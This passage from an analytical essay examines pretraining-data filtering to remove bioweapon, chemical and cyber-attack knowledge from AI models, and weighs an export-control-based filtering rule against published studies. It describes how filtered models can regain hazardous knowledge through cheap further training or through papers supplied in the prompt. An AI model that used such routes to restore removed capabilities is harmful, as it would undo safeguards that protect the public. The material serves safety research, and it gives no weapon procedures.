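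The team tested the models with questions about biological threats and with ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Filter throughout training | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, each answer scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

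On the harder version of the threat questions, the filtered models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they showed almost no knowledge of the material. Their other abilities declined little or not at all. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

This filter's keyword list selects documents by subject, so it also takes in general techniques and defensive work. A published sample of 100 terms includes "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a common liquid for growing cells, and "firefly luciferase", a protein that biologists use as a glowing marker. It also includes "antimicrobial surfaces", "clinical and serological follow-up" and the "moving epidemic method", which health agencies use to judge how bad a flu season is. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but between 42 and 56 per cent of what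 it flagged was harmless.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The most accurate was to give a large language model a written definition of harmful content and ask it to flag documents that matched. This took too much computation to run on a whole training corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Filtering with it cut the trained model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, about a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the other tests at the chosen setting.

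In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep knowledge of biology. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

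Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the stand-in. They trained a model on a filtered corpus and, during training, repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the missing knowledge to a model with a billion parameters then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Companies disclose much less about what they remove. OpenAI wrote, in a model card quoted by Fortune (2025), that it had filtered harmful content from one model's training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for harmful content, personal data and material unsuitable for work, and promises future detection tailored to individual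 harms. These descriptions classify the material by subject and do not mention development, production or use.

### Export law in filters and benchmarks

O'Brien's team and Chen's both measured hazardous knowledge with a set of questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues spent more than $200,000 writing its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). They consulted export law only to find out what they could publish. Subject specialists flagged sensitive questions for removal, and outside lawyers helped the team check the rest against the EAR and the American arms rules.

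The hazard categories came from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take. The team had removed sensitive and export-controlled information, so the questions instead cover earlier steps, neighbouring topics and single components. O'Brien's team built its keyword list from papers that came from the same project. Its filter therefore learned to recognise material related to controlled knowledge, using public papers that export law would exempt.

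*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filtering by export-control definitions. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences rather than text, and biologists use them to predict things like how a mutation will affect a virus. The study divided viral proteins into nested groups, one of which contained proteins from human-infecting viruses on the Australia Group's pathogen list or on American lists of dangerous agents. But the team used this group only to test its models. The filters it applied to the training data removed broader groups, such as proteins from all viruses that infect humans.

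None of these filters or benchmarks uses the legal definitions of development, production and use, and apparently no one has publicly proposed that one should. The rule below is therefore constructed from the export-control texts, and no developer has tested it.

### A candidate rule

A developer who borrowed from export law could remove a passage from the training data if it gives information for developing or producing an item on a list of dangerous items, and if that information is peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. The developer would keep everything else. This rule would apply whether or not the passage had been published.

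The developer could not use the Commerce Control List as it stands, because 1E001 also covers the design of gas masks. The developer would need a shorter list of pathogens, toxins, chemical agents and perhaps the machines for spreading them. With such a list, the filter would keep a paper on Dulbecco's medium and a guideline for treating anthrax. It would remove the steps specific to growing a listed organism, including those in a vaccine maker's records.

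The argument for the rule depends on four claims:

- Attackers need development and production information, and most defenders do not.
- People and classifiers can apply the categories consistently.
- Governments have used the categories for decades, which shows that they work.
- The categories still make sense without the exclusion for published information.

### Attack and defence

The ten kinds of document considered earlier gave the first claim mixed support, and the WMDP questions provide another check. Li and colleagues divided a chemical attack into parts without export categories in mind, so their division is an independent account of what an attacker needs to know. The right-hand column of the table shows how the candidate rule would treat each part.

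| Subject of the chemistry questions | Number | Likely result under the candidate rule |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the materials | 130 | Mostly kept, since it is not peculiar to a listed item |
| Synthesis, purification and analysis | 119 | Removed where peculiar to a listed chemical |
| Obtaining ingredients | 41 | Kept |
| Deployment and avoiding detection | 80 | Mostly kept, except for building a device |
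| Miscellaneous | 42 | Varies |

The rule would remove much of the knowledge in the second row, but the benchmark has 121 questions on obtaining ingredients, deployment and avoiding detection, slightly more than the 119 on making and checking the chemical. These counts reflect which questions the authors chose to write and don't measure danger. Still, the specialists who planned the benchmark clearly thought that much of an attacker's knowledge lay outside production.

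The pattern is similar in computer security, where about a fifth of the questions (454 of 2,225) concern breaking into a system and what an intruder does afterwards, often with well-known tools. An attacker who runs somebody else's tool is operating it, so the candidate rule would keep instructions for doing so.

A defender of the rule can reply that the filter only needs to remove one step that every attacker has to take, and that someone who cannot make an agent has nothing to deploy. This reply is fairly strong for biological agents, which are hard to obtain and which most attackers would have to grow. It is weaker for toxic chemicals that industry sells by the tonne, and it fails for hacking tools that anyone can download.

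The other difficulty is that the rule would do less to hold back a novice than a competent microbiologist who lacks a few special steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A novice lacks general laboratory skill, and the rule would leave material that teaches it in the training data. The microbiologist is also better able to find the missing steps elsewhere.

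The developer could extend the rule to general skills, but the model would then be less useful to defenders. Li and colleagues tried removing hazardous knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning, without protecting neighbouring subjects. One model's score on a standard virology test fell from 52 to 23 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A larger model's score on computer security fell from 84 to 46 per cent. Filtering is a different technique, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they illustrate the risk of treating a whole field as dangerous.

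The first claim is therefore about half right. In biology, knowledge specific to producing an agent is more useful to an attacker than to most defenders. In chemistry and computer security, much of the dangerous knowledge is about obtaining, operating or deploying things, and the rule would leave it in the training data.

### Whether people and machines would agree

Export law gives little reason to expect two people to label a difficult document the same way. The control lists often don't settle how an item should be classified, so agencies let unsure exporters ask for an official classification. The Inspector General's 2004 audit found that senior Commerce officials and the Defense Department disagreed about whether "use" meant all six activities.

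An official's classification of an item can be far from an ordinary person's understanding of it. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court overturned a man's conviction for trying to export rifle scopes without a licence. The State Department had determined that the scopes were military items because their maker built them to military specifications, but it had not published that determination, and a buyer could not have told which list a scope was on by looking at it. The court found that the evidence did not show the man knew he needed a licence, and it sharply criticised the department's reliance on an unpublished ruling.

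*United States v. Roth* (2011) concerned information from an Air Force project to control drones with plasma devices. John Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor who worked on the project, gave graduate students from China and Iran access to its data and took some of it to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. An appeals court upheld his conviction and held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data fell under the munitions list. The officer who warned Roth knew what the project was for and who was paying for it, but a person labelling an isolated document might not.

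These cases are weak evidence about how often people disagree. Both concern the arms rules rather than the Commerce list, and neither was decided by the difference between production and use. Courts also hear only disputed classifications, so most classifications may be easy. A better test would have specialists independently label the same few hundred scientific documents, once by subject and once by the candidate rule, and compare how often they agreed under each. That would cost far less than training a model.

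There seems to be no public test of how well AI systems assign ECCNs. The nearest equivalent is *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark for assigning customs tariff codes to goods. Tariff classification is also difficult, but the product is already known, whereas a training filter has to work out from a page of text which item the page concerns, what stage it describes, and whether the information is peculiar to that item. If a classifier got each of these right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all three right about 86 per cent of the time.

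The Anthropic experiment gives a reason for concern about written rules like the candidate rule, which is more technical than the definition the researchers tested. The model that applied their definition scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure combining how many harmful documents it caught with how often its flags were correct, but the researchers had generated the test documents with versions of the same language model. When they added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than an unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from invented ones, and that harm may be harder to define in a prompt than to learn from examples.

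Results would probably be better now, because the classifier in that experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, and a developer could train a classifier on examples that specialists had labelled under the candidate rule. Labelling errors also matter less than one might expect. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains with enough computing power. However, this also removes more harmless text, which the candidate rule was meant to avoid.

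One advantage of a classifier over licensing officers is that it applies the same standard to every document. The developer needs a filter that works, whether or not the Commerce and Defense Departments would agree with each decision. So human disagreement is a problem mainly when it makes the labelled examples inconsistent.

### What long use of the categories shows

Governments have applied the three stages across many industries for decades, which shows that companies can learn the categories and officials can administer them. It is much weaker evidence that the categories separate dangerous information from harmless information, because export law rarely relies on them alone to do that.

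For a controlled document, the category is usually only the first step, and an official then considers the recipient and the purpose. BIS approved the great majority of deemed export applications, mostly with conditions. Officials therefore thought most of these recipients could have the information, even though they didn't regard it as harmless.

An export official can approve particular recipients, but a training filter removes a document for everyone, including the vaccine makers and public laboratories that the official would approve. If a developer had used the deemed export categories as a filter, it would have withheld nearly everything that BIS decided to release. The amended controls on intrusion software, which exempt work with the people responsible for repairs, also depend on knowing the recipient.

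The licensing record also cannot show how much harm the categories prevented. Nobody can count the weapons that a foreign programme failed to build because it was denied a drawing, or separate the effect of the categories from the effects of intelligence work, expense and ordinary secrecy.

But a developer could restore the second step by controlling who gets the knowledge instead of deleting it for everyone. Li and colleagues suggest offering the public a model without the hazardous knowledge and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the unrestricted one. O'Brien and colleagues mention a cheaper option, in which a provider trains one filtered model and lets trusted users connect it to a database of the missing documents. This could work because their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user included it in the prompt.

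Researchers are also trying to build the division into the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part for some users and keep it for others. Anthropic has experimented with an access-control method called GRAM, but has not tested it on its largest models or used it in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

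With controlled access, the categories would work roughly as they do in export law. A document about producing a listed agent would go into the restricted part, and a person would decide who could use that part. Mistakes would do less harm, because a mask engineer with an account could still use a wrongly classified paper on mask filters. However, the provider would have to check users' identities and purposes, and it could not restrict people who had downloaded the model's weights. Anyone who releases the weights must either include the knowledge for everyone or leave it out.

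### Filtering what anyone can read

The definitions do not depend on secrecy. Information peculiar to producing a toxin remains so after a journal publishes it, so a classifier could apply the candidate rule to published text. Without the exclusion for published information, the rule would cover more text, and removing that text might not achieve anything.

The free-speech reason for exempting published information does not apply to a training filter, which does not stop anyone from publishing an article. The concern for open science applies only in part, because scientists could still read the literature but would have less help from the model in searching and understanding it.

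The argument from futility is more serious, because two experiments suggest that a filter is easier to get around when the information it removes is publicly available. O'Brien's team wrote questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model that can search the web may find such a paper by itself, and by late 2026 many models work as agents that routinely search.

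Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further on the missing texts. Restoring the lost knowledge in O'Brien's filtered models took up to 305 million tokens of extra training, more than ten times what it took to undo the best methods that developers apply after training. Yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of that size costs less than $100 in computing, and less than $80 for even the largest of their own protein models. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data.

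Protein sequences are in public databases, so anyone can quickly assemble the data a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training texts on biological threats are harder to collect, and that doing so might take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. The suppression method in *DETER* would further increase the amount of text needed. A filter is therefore easiest to undo when the information it removes is easy to find, which was also the original reason for exempting published information from export controls.

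One reply is that an attacker who can find the papers does not need the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which a person could use directly. It is reassuring only if the model adds little to what the papers say, but a model can also explain a paper to a beginner, combine it with others and suggest what went wrong with an experiment. A filter that removes the paper but leaves these general abilities may remove the part of the model's help that an attacker could most easily get elsewhere.

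The exclusion can therefore be dropped without making the rule incoherent, but the benefit depends on how people use the model. Dropping it helps most with a downloadable model that has no web access, in a subject where good texts are scattered or hard to understand. It helps little with an agent that can read the same papers as its user.

### Errors in a million documents

Even an accurate filter can remove far more harmless text than hazardous text, because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose that a corpus contains a million documents and that 1,000 of them are hazardous. A filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the rest. The numbers are invented, and give this result:

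| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Kept | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 per cent of the documents the filter removes are hazardous. Even if it removed only 0.1 per cent of the harmless documents, about half of what it removed would be harmless.

Test results can hide this. More than a third of the documents in the labelled collection that O'Brien's team assembled were hazardous, compared with one in a thousand in this example. A filter with the same error rates on both will be wrong about a much larger share of the documents it flags in this example than in the labelled collection.

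The harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake usually resemble its targets. Losing 9,990 of them at random from a million documents would hardly matter, but suppose that 20,000 of the harmless documents are about treating, detecting or protecting against the same agents, and that all the mistakes fall among them. The model then loses half of the corpus's material on defence, although the whole corpus shrinks by only 1.1 per cent. A general test of knowledge might not reveal the loss. In the final phase of one training run, O'Brien's team replaced removed documents with flagged ones that its classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. This precaution is sensible, but general biology papers cannot replace a manual on decontaminating a building.

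If the 50 hazardous documents that remain repeat what was in the other 950, the model can still learn some of it. Rathi and Radford note that models which learn efficiently may need only a few mislabelled examples. But 50 scattered fragments might not add up to a usable procedure, and the percentage caught would be the same in either case.

The candidate rule would change both kinds of error. Suppose the share of harmless documents wrongly removed falls to 0.5 per cent because the rule spares defensive text, but the rule catches only 80 per cent of hazardous documents because it misses texts such as sprayer manuals. The developer would then keep 4,995 more harmless documents and 150 more hazardous ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the 150 contain. It may well be good if the provider also monitors the model's answers. For a downloadable model, which nobody can recall after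 release, a developer might reasonably prefer the cruder filter.

Some of these losses come from judging whole documents. An exporter can remove the chapter on growing the organism from a vaccine record and send the rest, and a training filter can do something similar with the token-level method. Rathi and Radford found that, for any given loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than removing documents. The candidate rule probably needs to work at the token level, since development and production information often shares a document with material worth keeping.

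### Which parts could transfer

A filter could borrow parts of export law without using the three stages, and lists of items are the easiest to borrow. Maiwald and colleagues matched pathogen lists from the Australia Group and the United States to a standard species database almost automatically. They had to add nine entries by hand, remove one false match, and add three viruses whose records did not show that they infect people.

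The same experiment suggests that filtering by a narrow list can achieve much of the effect of filtering by a broad one. In one size of model, removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses, about 0.1 per cent of the training data, had more than 60 per cent of the effect on performance on viral proteins that removing all viral proteins and their close relatives had, at 4.8 per cent of the data. Human-infecting viruses are still a wider group than the export list, and nobody has trained a model with that list as the filter.

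Lists are harder to apply to text, because a pathogen's name appears in treatment guidelines as well as in production protocols. Anthropic's researchers found that adding a list of dangerous names to their trained classifier brought no consistent improvement. A list is probably more useful for telling labelers which agents matter than for searching documents. The developer would also have to keep the list up to date, and changes to it would not affect models already trained.

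The "required" test could help with labelling too. Someone labelling a passage could ask whether it would be equally useful for work on a harmless relative of the listed organism, and keep it if so. This would keep the papers on cell culture and glowing markers that a subject filter may remove. It would also keep most of what beginners need, so a developer worried mainly about beginners would have to rely on other safeguards or accept a broader filter in a few subjects.

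The export rules exempt some protective items by name, such as vaccines and medical isolators, and these exemptions would transfer well to a training-data filter if the developer rewrote them for text. The developer could list kinds of material to keep regardless of the agent they concern: treatment, diagnosis, surveillance, protective equipment, decontamination and safe disposal. Li and colleagues similarly left most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of their benchmark. The exemptions should apply to passages rather than whole records, because otherwise a production method could stay in the training data as part of an exempt vaccine record. Exemptions that depend on packaging, regulatory approval or the recipient would have to stay with the systems that control access.

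The stages would need the most change. An AI developer could treat development and production as one category, as 1E001 does, which would avoid most arguments about where one ends and the other begins. It should decide item by item whether to keep operating knowledge. BIS names individual activities in particular entries where the general definition of "use" would leave too much uncontrolled. A developer could similarly keep manuals for detectors and protective suits but remove those for equipment whose main danger comes from operating it.
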